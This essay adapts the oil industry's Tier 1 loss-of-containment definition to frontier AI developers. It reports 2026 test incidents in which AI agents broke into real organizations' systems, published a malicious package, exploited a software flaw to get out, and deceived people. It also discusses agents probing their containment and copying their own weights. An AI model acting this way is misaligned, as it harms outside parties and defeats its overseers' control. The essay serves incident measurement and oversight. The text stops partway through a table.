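# Defining a Tier 1 loss-of-containment event for frontier AI developers

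## What is a Tier 1 event in process safety, and why look for one in AI?

Process safety is the branch of industrial safety that aims to keep hazardous materials and energy inside the tanks, pipes and vessels meant to hold them. Its worst class of failure is the Tier 1 event, an unplanned or uncontrolled release that does serious damage or is large enough, for the type of material released, that it could have done so. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade association of the US oil and gas industry, defines the term in its recommended practice API RP 754. Refineries and chemical plants use the definition to count their worst releases consistently across sites and years.

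Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can also lose control of something dangerous. A thief may copy a model out of secure storage, or a model may take actions that its operators never allowed. A precedent makes it easier to decide which of these failures deserve a top class of their own, and the chemical industry's precedent is unusually exact.

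### From Texas City to a common measure

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a hydrocarbon processing unit when a distillation tower flooded and its pressure rose too high. Hydrocarbons burst from a vent stack, and a series of explosions followed. The accident killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, many of them in or around work trailers near the stack, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

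Two inquiries followed the disaster. At the CSB's urging, BP formed and paid for an independent eleven-member panel, the Baker Panel, which reported in January 2007. It found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries and wanted the company's board of directors to monitor safety performance closely, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The CSB, not the panel, was responsible for finding the root causes of the explosion. The CSB's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), followed in March and listed process safety metrics among its key issues.

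In a later review of its recommendations, the CSB (2022) wrote that neither BP nor the refining and chemical sectors had an effective system of indicators for judging their own performance. It said they typically tracked personal safety, such as "slips, trips and falls". A refinery can reduce these injuries year after year while its risk of an explosion grows, because the two have different causes. The CSB therefore recommended that the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union jointly lead the writing of a voluntary consensus standard on process safety indicators.

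The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) had already authorized a metrics project in 2006, and it published its first definitions in December 2007. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up CCPS in 1985, and it now has more than 225 corporate members. The American Petroleum Institute (API) based the first edition of RP 754, published in 2010, on the CCPS definitions and issued revised editions in 2016 and 2021. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) gives this history and keeps CCPS's definitions consistent with API's, so that a company can use either document and reach the same classification. In October 2022 the CSB closed its recommendation to API, accepting API's response as an alternative to what it had asked for. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reported that the agency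 counted the development and tracking of indicators among the advances since the explosion. The CSB was judging the results of its own advice, and its judgment does not by itself establish that catastrophic releases have become rarer.

### The four tiers

API RP 754 has four tiers, and CCPS arranges them with the few worst events at the top and the many small warnings at the bottom.

Tier 1 covers the losses of primary containment with the greatest consequences. A loss of primary containment is any unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the equipment meant to keep it in. Tier 2 covers releases with lesser consequences, such as a worker's injury that needs more than first aid or a fire that costs $2,500. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open, pressure exceeding its safe limit, or an inspector finding a pipe wall too thin. Tier 4 measures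 how well the plant runs its safety management, through audits, reviews and surveys of whether staff follow procedures.

Only the top two tiers lend themselves to comparison between companies. Tier 3 and Tier 4 figures depend too much on the particular plant, and their direction can mislead: CCPS notes that a plant with a new near-miss program often sees its reports go up at first, which is a good sign, because people have started to notice and report. A Tier 1 count has no such ambiguity so long as the definition is tight. To compare a large refinery with a small one, companies divide the count by hours worked:

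Tier 1 rate = (number of Tier 1 events ÷ total work hours) × 200,000

The multiplier is roughly the number of hours a hundred full-time people work in a year. A site with 2 million work hours and one Tier 1 event has a rate of 0.1. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) says that throughput and a fire-and-explosion index were also considered as denominators, but hours were chosen because companies already have the figure, it bears some relation to harm, and it fits many kinds of plant.

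### The Tier 1 test

A release has to come from a "process", a term that takes in reactors, pipes, storage tanks, boilers and the warehouses that feed them. It has to be unplanned or uncontrolled. And it has to lead to at least one of the following, in the American Petroleum Institute's list:

- an injury that keeps an employee or contractor off work on any later day, or the death of one;
- the hospital admission or death of anyone else, such as a visitor or a neighbor;
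- an official order for the community to evacuate or shelter indoors, even as a precaution;
- a fire or explosion with direct costs of $100,000 or more;
- an unignited release that reaches the threshold quantity for the material within any one-hour period;
- a discharge through a pressure-relief system that reaches the threshold quantity and also has one of four further effects;
- an emission that breaks the terms of a permit, reaches the threshold quantity and has one of the same four effects.

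The four effects are liquid raining out of the vapor, material reaching a potentially unsafe location, an on-site evacuation or shelter order that is more than a precaution, and a protective measure for the public such as a road closure.

Any one item is enough to make a release a Tier 1 event. The material need not be toxic or flammable, so steam, hot water, nitrogen and compressed air all qualify if somebody gets hurt. The release also need not cause the harm directly. In CCPS's published examples, a leak is a Tier 1 event if a scaffold builder working nearby falls from a ladder while fleeing it and misses a day of work as a result. A small spill also qualifies if an operator slips and is injured while responding to it. If the operator slips several hours later, during the clean-up, the injury is an ordinary workplace accident and is not counted.

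A release has to be only one of "unplanned or uncontrolled", so a planned release can still count if it gets out of control. In one CCPS case, a worker wearing goggles deliberately drains caustic soda from a point where the pressure is higher than expected. It sprays into the worker's eyes, and the resulting lost workday makes this a Tier 1 event. In another case, a crew lets 350 kg of nitrogen escape while replacing a valve. The amount is above the Tier 2 threshold, but there was no loss of containment because the crew expected the release, took precautions and kept it within the estimated amount.

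A Tier 1 event requires a release from containment, so a serious accident does not always qualify. Suppose hydrogen flows backward into another part of a plant and explodes inside the equipment, causing more than $100,000 of damage. If nothing reached the open air, this is not Tier 1, because the gas only moved from one closed system into another. CCPS would still have the company investigate it fully as a possible Tier 3 event. By contrast, when a tank overflows into the dike around it, the full spill counts even if the dike catches all of it. The dike is secondary containment, a barrier that limits the effect of material that has already escaped the first one. CCPS counts the spill because a Tier 1 release points to weaknesses in several layers of protection, whether or not the last layer held.

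The money and evacuation triggers are also narrowly defined. Direct cost covers repairs, like-for-like replacement and clean-up, but not fines, inspection costs or lost business. A hydrogen explosion that needed $300,000 of repairs and caused $4 million in lost production therefore counts as $300,000. An evacuation counts only if someone with the authority to order one does so. A precautionary order from the fire department triggers Tier 1, but school administrators sending everyone home because of a refinery smell does not, nor does an off-duty police officer telling the neighbors to leave.

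### How the quantity table works

The threshold quantity is the part of the test that a release can meet without hurting anyone. It is a proxy for the harm the release could have caused, and it varies with how dangerous the material is. The American Petroleum Institute sorts materials into eight categories, six of which appear here.

| Material | Tier 1, outdoors | Tier 1, indoors | Tier 2, outdoors |
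|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal if inhaled, most toxic category | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Toxic if inhaled | 100 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| Flammable gases | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| Highly flammable liquids | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg |
| Less flammable liquids; non-toxic gases that displace oxygen, such as nitrogen | 2,000 kg | 200 kg | 200 kg |
| Strong acids and bases | none | none | 1,000 kg |

The Tier 1 threshold is 400 times higher for nitrogen than for the deadliest vapors. Indoor thresholds are a tenth of the outdoor ones, since a closed building has more people close by and fewer ways out. Outdoors, Tier 2 starts at a tenth of the Tier 1 threshold. A material with several hazards takes the category that gives the most severe tier. The 2021 edition removed the Tier 1 threshold for strong acids and bases.

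For mixtures, CCPS gives a shortcut that converts each component's weight to a percentage of its own threshold and adds the percentages. Suppose a fitting fails and releases 4,000 pounds of a mixture of 30% formaldehyde, 45% methanol and 25% water. The 1,200 pounds of formaldehyde are 27.3% of its 4,400-pound threshold, and the 1,800 pounds of methanol are 81.8% of its 2,200-pound threshold. Water has no threshold, so it doesn't count. The sum is 109.1%, which is over 100%, so the release is Tier 1 even though neither chemical reached its threshold alone.

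The threshold applies to the largest amount released in any single hour. CCPS gives the example of a plant where staff trace an unexplained flow of natural gas to an open valve, which has been venting for six months and has lost a million pounds of gas. The steady rate was about 100 kg an hour, which is above the Tier 2 threshold of 50 kg and below the Tier 1 threshold of 500 kg, so the event is Tier 2. A leak that stays below the hourly threshold never reaches Tier 1 on quantity, however much gas is lost in total. The hourly measure suits the hazard, since a sudden cloud can burn or poison people in a way that a thin, steady plume usually cannot, but the threshold could have been based on total loss instead.

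When nobody knows when a spill began, a company may assume either that all of it happened within one hour or that it began just after the last inspection that found no spill. If 10 barrels of solvent are found two hours after that inspection, the first assumption makes the spill Tier 1 and the second makes it Tier 2. CCPS lets the company choose between the two but expects it to choose consistently.

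If the released material ignites, companies ignore the quantity and classify the event only by the direct cost of the damage, which CCPS treats as the release's full potential for harm. CCPS gives the example of a cracked furnace tube that releases 13,000 pounds of flammable gas, nearly twelve times the Tier 1 threshold, and causes a fire that does $75,000 of damage. That event is Tier 2. With $2,000 of damage, it would have been neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. If the same gas had escaped within an hour without igniting, the event would have been Tier 1. The rule has some logic, since the threshold estimates possible harm and a fire shows the actual harm, but it means a release can rank lower because it burned.

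### Severity points and three worked cases

Tier 1 events range from a burned ankle to the Texas City refinery explosion, so the standard also scores their severity. Each event gets 1, 3, 9 or 27 points under each of five headings, and the company adds them up. Reporting the score was optional until the 2021 edition made it mandatory.

| Points | People | Fire or explosion | Quantity released | Community | Environment |
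|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker needs more than first aid | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 times the threshold | Official evacuation, shelter order or road closure under 3 hours | $100,000 to $1 million in clean-up |
| 3 | Worker off work, or an outsider needs more than first aid | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 times | Over 3 hours (evacuation up to 24) | $1 million to $10 million, or small-scale harm to wildlife |
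| 9 | One worker dies, or one outsider enters hospital | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 times | Evacuation of 24 to 48 hours | $10 million to $100 million, or medium-scale harm |
| 27 | Several workers die, one outsider dies, or several enter hospital | $100 million or more | 27 times or more | Evacuation over 48 hours | $100 million or more, or large-scale harm |

The lowest score is normally 1, and the highest is 135, for an event that scores 27 under all five headings. The Texas City explosion, which killed fifteen people, would have scored 27 under the first heading alone.

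Three cases show how the test and the score work together. In the first, a flange fails outdoors and 600 kg of flammable gas escapes within an hour, without igniting or hurting anyone. The threshold is 500 kg, so this is Tier 1. The release scores 1 point because it is 1.2 times the threshold, and no other heading applies.

In the second case, 300 kg of the same gas escapes in the same place. That is below the Tier 1 threshold of 500 kg but above the Tier 2 threshold of 50 kg, so the event is Tier 2 and gets no severity score, because only Tier 1 events are scored. Inside a building, the Tier 1 threshold is 50 kg, so the same release would be six times the threshold and would count as a Tier 1 event with 3 points.

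In the third case, a steam trap, a device that periodically lets condensed water out of a steam line, discharges beside a walkway and burns a passing contractor's ankle, and the contractor misses work the next day. CCPS classifies a nearly identical accident to an operator as Tier 1. Steam traps are supposed to discharge, but nobody planned when this one would or controlled where the steam went. The table of threshold quantities has no row for steam, and none is needed, because the injury is a trigger by itself. The injury scores 3 points, compared with 1 for the 600 kg of gas.

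That comparison looks like a ranking, but the American Petroleum Institute warns against reading it as one. It says the points are there to tell one Tier 1 event from another, that they do not equate harms under different headings, and that a higher score does not make an event "worse". This is hard to reconcile with adding the points together, since a worker's death and $10 million of fire damage then both contribute 9. CCPS goes further and defines a severity rate, which is the total points of all Tier 1 events divided by hours worked. Any single scale for unlike harms has this difficulty. The industry has accepted it and publishes the points under each heading alongside the total.

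The quantity column counts only what got past secondary containment, while the Tier 1 test counts everything that left the first vessel. An overflow of about 7,000 kg of highly flammable liquid into a dike is seven times the Tier 1 threshold. If the dike holds all of it and little evaporates, the release is still Tier 1, but on a literal reading it earns no points for quantity.

### Three rules that carry over

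Pressure-relief valves open on purpose, to stop a vessel from bursting. The American Petroleum Institute still counts the discharge as a loss of primary containment, because it is unplanned. Unlike with an ordinary leak, quantity alone is not enough to place the discharge in a higher tier, and one of the four further effects must also occur. In a CCPS example, a valve vents 300 pounds of propane during an upset. If there are no ill effects, the event is at most Tier 3. If people on site have to shelter indoors, and not merely as a precaution, it is Tier 2.

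A frozen valve that opens at 30% of its set pressure goes through the same test as one that opens correctly. CCPS also judges these discharges by what actually happened rather than what might have happened. If a cloud of flammable vapor reaches a work platform with open access, the platform counts as an unsafe location even when nobody is on it. If the wind carries the cloud the other way, the event is not Tier 1, even with a worker on the platform. This is an odd contrast with the quantity threshold for ordinary leaks, which doesn't depend on circumstances, so 2,000 pounds of gas escaping in a remote corner of a facility is Tier 1 regardless of who was near.

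The institute excludes research and development laboratories, along with office buildings, most transport, and new construction that has never held process fluids, but it includes pilot plants. A laboratory provides controlled conditions for experiments, while a pilot plant makes the equivalent of a salable product, whether or not anyone sells it. The exclusion depends on where the material came from, not where the damage occurred. When hydrocarbon fumes from a refinery's sewer enter its quality-control laboratory and start a $5,000 fire, CCPS calls that Tier 2 because the fumes came from the process. AI developers run their newest models in-house for months of training, testing and everyday work, and whoever defines a Tier 1 event for AI will have to decide whether that is more like a laboratory or a pilot plant.

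The last rule determines in advance who records the event. The responsible party does, regardless of fault. This is whoever has the job of running the facility safely, which may be the owner or a hired operator. To identify that party, the institute suggests asking who answers for the facility's performance, who builds the prevention programs, and who would investigate an accident and put things right. If an outside truck driver forgets to close a valve at a loading rack and a Tier 1 quantity of fuel spills, the company that runs the rack records the event, since it wrote the procedures and let the driver in. A company whose contractor wrecks a tank on a turnkey job records the event even if it has no contractual liability for the damage. Two pipeline companies that share a right of way each record a Tier 1 event if a fire on one line ruptures the other.

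A model made by one company often runs on a second company's computers and inside a third company's product. If an AI standard didn't specify which company must count an event, each could assume that another had counted it.

### The AI terms, and what a top class would be for

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. The weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's permission. Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of weights out of secure storage. An outsider, an employee or, in principle, the model itself could do it.

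Deployment means making a model available for use. It is internal when only the developer's own staff and systems use the model, and external when customers do. The developer places safeguards between the model and its users, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and limiting who gets access. A user who gets past these safeguards may gain uplift, which is the ability to cause more harm than they could have without the model.

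An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools over many steps. It can fix a broken program by opening the files, editing the code, running it and trying again, with whatever permissions its operator gave it, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about the program. An agent can therefore fail by taking a wrong action as well as by giving a wrong answer.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework, the document that sets out its rules for risky models, calls for stronger safeguards. Examples would be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer networks. A capability threshold describes how hazardous a model is, so despite its name it is more like the rows of the chemical table than the threshold quantities, in kilograms, in the columns.

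These terms give four candidates for a top class: theft or leak of the weights, unauthorized or premature deployment, dangerous help that reaches users, and agents that act outside their limits. Putting some of them in one class would serve the purposes CCPS gives for industry-wide metrics, which are to show changes in performance, let companies compare themselves with one another, and warn of worse events. To do this, the definition has to meet some criteria that CCPS also lists. Different trained people who look at the same event should reach the same result, pressure for a particular outcome should not change that result, and an outsider should be able to audit it.

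Those demands explain much of what looks fussy in the chemical rules. The thresholds are set before any accident, an evacuation counts only if an official orders it, and the responsible party cannot attribute the event to a contractor afterward. An AI developer that discovers a stolen model or a runaway agent will face commercial, legal and political pressure to call the event minor. If the definition left severity to the developer's judgment at the time, nobody could compare the resulting counts.

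Tier 1 also has to stay small. If it included every successful chatbot jailbreak, the count would run to thousands and a theft of model weights would be hard to spot among them. But if it required mass casualties, the count might stay at zero until it was too late to learn from it. The oil industry set its Tier 1 threshold low enough to include some releases that hurt nobody, and left lesser releases to the lower tiers.

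The American Petroleum Institute states that its guide, API RP 754, changes no company's legal duties and that the law prevails where the two conflict. Refineries send their Tier 1 and Tier 2 data to the institute each year, and the institute publishes industry totals. They report separately to regulators under whatever rules apply. An AI class could likewise work alongside statutory reporting, providing a count for comparison while leaving developers' duties to the authorities unchanged.

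## What would "containment" mean at an AI developer?

A storage tank's operator knows what it is meant to hold, but an AI developer has three things to contain: the model's weights, its dangerous abilities, and the actions of a running agent. Each has its own barriers, and containment of any one can fail while the other two remain contained.

| What the developer holds in | Primary barrier | Secondary barrier | Release |
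|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access controls on the storage and servers where the files sit | Encryption whose key the thief lacks; a network gateway that cuts off large transfers | A usable copy reaches a machine outside the developer's control |
| Dangerous ability | Training to refuse, filters, limits on who gets an account | Misuse monitoring, account closures, warnings to likely victims | Someone the safeguards should have stopped gets dangerous help |
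| An agent's actions | A sandbox, narrow permissions, a stated scope | Live monitoring, a shutdown switch, credentials the operator can revoke | An action outside the limits takes effect |

### Three ways out

Model weights are the closest equivalent to a material in a tank, because they are stored in a definite place and someone has to move them. A thief who copies the encrypted weights without the key has passed the first barrier but still cannot run the model.

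A developer can lose containment of a dangerous capability without losing the model's weights, because people can use a model over the internet without holding its weights. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only for limited testing. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, Anthropic was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. A definition of containment based on weights would not count this incident as a loss, but one based on capability would, because a restricted model reached people Anthropic had not approved.

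Some limits on an agent are technical barriers, such as a sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment. Others are rules, such as a list of the systems the agent may touch, which it can break without getting past a technical barrier. This happened in a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed on August 4, 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, and the agent then deceived real people. No agent escaped a sandbox, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, a commentary for company lawyers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) nevertheless puts the case on the same level of a loss-of-control scale as two others from that summer, and notes that nobody had specifically authorized the actions.

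*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A containment test can apply sooner, when the agent crosses the limit, before anyone knows the consequences.

A developer can be strong on one barrier and weak on another. The research organization RAND has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights from theft. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder points out that the scale does not rate whether a sandbox would contain an agent.

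Most of the secondary barriers in the table are weaker than a dike. The American Petroleum Institute defines secondary containment as an impermeable physical barrier, and a dike holds a spill even if nobody has noticed it. Monitoring and account closures work only after a person or program notices something.

Filters make it hard to say where the primary barrier ends. Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer and a filter deletes it before the user sees it. If the training to refuse is the primary barrier and the filter is the secondary one, this is like a spill into a dike, which the industrial rule would count. A large service might then record such events constantly, though none of them had reached anyone. The institute faced a similar choice with double-walled tanks. It treats a closed double-walled tank as primary containment but the outer wall of an open-topped one as secondary, based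 on whether the material ever touches the atmosphere. The equivalent for a chatbot is whether the answer reaches the user, so it makes more sense to treat training, filters and account limits as one primary barrier and to count a release only when the answer gets through all of them.

### Where the analogy strains

An operator can detect a leaking tank by noticing that some of the contents are missing. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can detect the copy only from records of who read the file and what crossed the network, and may never find out if those records are poor.

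Agents can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests, the earliest in April. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. An annual count of AI events would therefore need revising as old ones come to light, and a low figure for the latest year would be weak evidence that few events had occurred.

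Clean-up differs across the three kinds of release. The industrial severity score counts the cost of clean-up, but stolen weights cannot be cleaned up, because the developer cannot recall the file or check that the thief has deleted it. A developer can close the account of someone who misused a model, but that person keeps whatever they learned. An agent's damage is easier to undo, at least in part, because the operator can revoke the credentials it took and rebuild the machines it entered. The length of exposure still matters. In one of Anthropic's three cases, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

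The harm can also occur long after the release and far from the developer. Most industrial triggers, such as an injury or an evacuation, occur within days and close to the plant. A person who gets help with a weapon from a model might use the weapon a year later in another country, and investigators might never trace it back to the model. A definition that required harm would miss most of the releases worth learning from.

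Other dangerous industries count the escape itself, whether or not it causes harm. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes several of their rules. US laboratories that do genetic engineering must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. In 2024 a nuclear utility notified its regulator because a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. A microbe is a closer match for model weights than crude oil is, because it multiplies, travels, and cannot be gathered up again. Ortega cites the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory, which killed 68 people within six weeks.

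The danger of a model depends on who has it, whereas propane burns the same way whoever owns it. The same ability to find software flaws helps a defender repair them and an attacker exploit them. The forum members who got into Mythos Preview reportedly avoided cybersecurity work, but a hostile intelligence service with the same login might not have. Judging the danger therefore seems to require the developer to guess the holder's intentions, which it will rarely know.

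The American Petroleum Institute's rule on unsafe locations avoids the guess by making an exception for places with a known exposure risk if only authorized people can enter or if barriers and warning signs keep others out. This exception covers vetted testers who use a model without its filters, but not the forum members, so under this rule their access was a release, whatever they did with the model.

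The last difference is that an AI agent, unlike a gas, can search for gaps in its containment. Three US agencies published guidance on agent incidents in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they want operators to design controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies also say the copying of model weights needs special attention as a channel. An agent that copied its own weights out would cause two kinds of release at once. Developers would have to test the barrier again for each new model, because a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold its successor as reliably as a steel tank holds propane from one year to the next.

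### Planned and unplanned releases

Products have to leave a plant, and its permits allow some emissions. The American Petroleum Institute does not count routine emissions from permitted sources. It does evaluate an "upset emission", which occurs when a source goes outside the documented conditions of its permit. These conditions can include the amount, rate, duration, timing and location of the emission.

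A normal product launch resembles a permitted emission. The developer decides which model will go to which customers, with which safeguards and from what date, and use within those terms is planned. An upset would be a departure from those terms, such as the wrong version of the model going live, a filter staying off for a week, or a limited test opening to everyone.

The comparison is weakest at the permit, which a company that runs a chimney does not usually write for itself. A developer largely writes its own launch terms, and it could make them so loose that nothing would ever fall outside them. The developer would have to put the terms in writing before the launch and let an outsider read them.

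Publishing a model's weights openly removes the barrier around them on purpose. It also removes much of the barrier around dangerous abilities, since anyone with the files can alter the model or run it without filters. The industrial test covers releases that are "unplanned or uncontrolled", and a developer no longer controls weights it has published. But if "uncontrolled" is read that way, every open model above some level of ability would be a Tier 1 event, and the count would become a judgment on the policy of open publishing.

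The nitrogen case from the chemical industry supports a narrower reading, because a release that went as the crew had planned was not a loss of containment. By the same reasoning, open publication is planned if the developer released the intended file at the intended time, after the checks its own rules require. An accidental upload, or a release that skipped a required check, is unplanned.

The remaining case is a model that turns out, months after publication, to be far more dangerous than its tests had suggested. This resembles an incident that CCPS counts, in which a worker drained caustic soda from a pipe at higher pressure than expected. But the worker's misjudgment caused an immediate spray on a known day, while misjudging a model may lead to no comparable event, only the discovery that the estimate was wrong. A test based on barriers gives no clear answer in this case.

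The industrial rules give a clearer answer for agents. AISI planned its agent's internet access but not what the agent did with it, so its test resembles the caustic soda case. Anthropic's models got out through a path left open by mistake. Irregular, the security-testing company whose environment it was, told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is a fair description of the mechanism, because the path was already open. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, by contrast, had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out. But the mechanism does not change the classification, because a valve left open can cause a loss of containment just as a burst pipe can. It does matter for the repair, since closing an open path does not stop an agent that can find new ones.

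### Are tests laboratories or pilot plants?

The American Petroleum Institute exempts research laboratories but not pilot plants. At first sight, tests of AI models look like laboratory work because they take place under controlled conditions and are meant to measure something.

The pilot plant is the better match because it is used partly to test the product's purity and quality, much as a pre-launch test is used to evaluate a model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that each round of its tests generally includes the model the customer intends to release. Testers also tend to remove safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities. Anthropic's models ran without the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have, and the company acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. A model can therefore be more hazardous during a pre-launch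 test than at any other time.

The Mondaq commentary compares the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and finds that, on the public accounts, all of the events happened during tests and none in ordinary commercial use. A laboratory exemption would therefore have excluded every one of them from a Tier 1 count for the summer of 2026. Official bodies have not treated tests as exempt. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described the October guidance as meant particularly for agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The OECD's public incident monitor also lists the Irregular cases, under *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). This entry is weak evidence, because software generated the text and the OECD, an intergovernmental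 body, states that it is not an official view.

There is a real argument for exempting test events. The developer that tests most would tend to record the most events, and a manager could get a clean count by testing less. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it would underestimate them. But the process industry already adjusts for activity by dividing Tier 1 events by hours worked, and AI developers could divide test events by the number of test runs. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which would be a respectable rate to publish.

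A model's attack during a test counts as a release only if it reaches a real system or a real person. If the model attacks a fictional company inside a sealed simulation, the test has worked and nothing has escaped.

### Who records an event in someone else's test

Tolling is a closer industrial counterpart to Irregular's case than the truck driver at the loading rack. In a tolling operation, a company with specialized equipment processes material that belongs to another company. The American Petroleum Institute tells the customer only to encourage the toller to consider applying the standard. The toller runs the equipment, so it would record its own releases, if it keeps a count at all.

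Irregular was in effect a toller. It built the simulated network, and its engineers gave a fictional target company a name that happened to match a real website's address. Anthropic supplied the models without their usual safeguards, along with a prompt stating that there was no internet access. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and lists precautions that either could have taken. Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document the setup and assumptions of each test.

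The institute's questions for finding the responsible party point partly to Irregular and partly to Anthropic. Irregular ran the facility. Both companies had a part in prevention and both investigated, but Anthropic's review uncovered the events. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which promises repairs without accepting all the blame.

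Having the developer record the event would be safer. Only the developer can decide to hand over a model with its safeguards off, and a small testing company may not belong to any reporting scheme, in which case its events would not be counted. The SC Media column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the objection that the buyer of a test relies on infrastructure it often cannot control. The loading-rack company could not control the truck driver either, but it records the spill because it wrote the procedures. A developer can likewise refuse to start a test until somebody has shown that the network is closed.

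Under this rule, one mistake could be counted several times. Irregular says that the public disclosures by several of its customers go back to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. If every developer recorded its own event, each company's figures would be right, but the industry total would be too high unless the entries shared a reference number. The rule would also put the event in AISI's test on Anthropic's record because the model was Anthropic's, even though AISI, a government institute, chose the settings, including the internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the two cases, describing Irregular's environment as misconfigured and AISI's internet access as deliberate. A count could do the same by noting who ran each test.

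### Counting broken claims instead of broken barriers

Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a definition of an incident that does not rely on containment. Before launching a frontier model to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger of a certain kind. The national security case adapts the safety cases that other researchers had proposed for AI.

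The argument's main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, for example that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Evidence for these claims might include an experiment in which novices with the model did no better than novices working alone. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the document, and the developer must report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

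In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert intercept and tamper with communications at critical infrastructure. It then finds the model helping an attacker do this at an electricity substation. The event is an incident because the claim is false, even if the attack caused no power outage.

He prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on duty who learn that their model will be used to amplify an attack on a water treatment plant may have no water or security expert to ask what is plausible. With a written case, the company has done much of that thinking before launch.

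Ortega's definition covers failures that leave every barrier intact. Suppose a customer with an ordinary account asks permitted questions, the filters work as designed, and the customer still gets serious help with an attack because the developer had underestimated the model. Nobody got past a safeguard, since the developer had set none to stop this. This may well not count as a release under a containment test, but it counts as a false claim under Ortega's. In principle, his definition also covers an openly published model that proves more dangerous than expected, although he leaves open whether and how his scheme should cover open weights.

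The containment test also covers some events that Ortega's proposal would miss. Ortega limits his proposal to publicly deployed models, which would exclude the test events of 2026, though he notes that developers could also write safety cases for internal use. A theft of weights counts only if it undermines a claim in the safety case, and a case about what customers can do with a model might not cover theft. A harm that the developer predicted may not count at all. If the safety case says that filters will fail once in a million conversations, a single failure at that rate does not contradict it.

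The weakest point is that developers write the claims used to identify incidents, so a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega sees this and suggests that a government body review each safety case beforehand and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back the vagueness he objects to in the OECD's wording. He also sets no standard of evidence for when an event "weakens" a claim, so one company might count a single successful jailbreak and another might ignore it. A government agency that wants early warning could accept that inconsistency, but a Tier 1 count needs consistency so that two developers with identical events report the same number.

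The precedents he cites look more like lists of barrier failures than arguments. Nuclear operators must report when the reactor's shutdown system is triggered, and genetics laboratories must report when an organism escapes. These tests are the same for every operator, and operators can't make them easier by claiming less.

A reviewed safety case might work better as the permit that a launch lacks. It would state in advance which people, abilities and actions the safeguards are meant to stop, and staff could then classify an event by whether it went beyond those terms. Evidence that the terms were wrong would still need reporting, but it need not count as a Tier 1 event until something gets out.

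## Which AI events do laws and official guidance already treat as the most serious?

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each defined a class of AI event that developers must report to the authorities. Three US federal agencies have defined another for voluntary use. Regulators collect reports so that someone can respond, while an industry count lets companies compare their records, so the two may need different boundaries. But the existing definitions show which events lawmakers were willing to call serious, and if Tier 1 ignored them, developers would have to classify every event twice.

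As of late 2026, these were the main rules.

| Rule | Events that trigger a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | Unauthorized access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| | Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury | Same |
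| | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Same |
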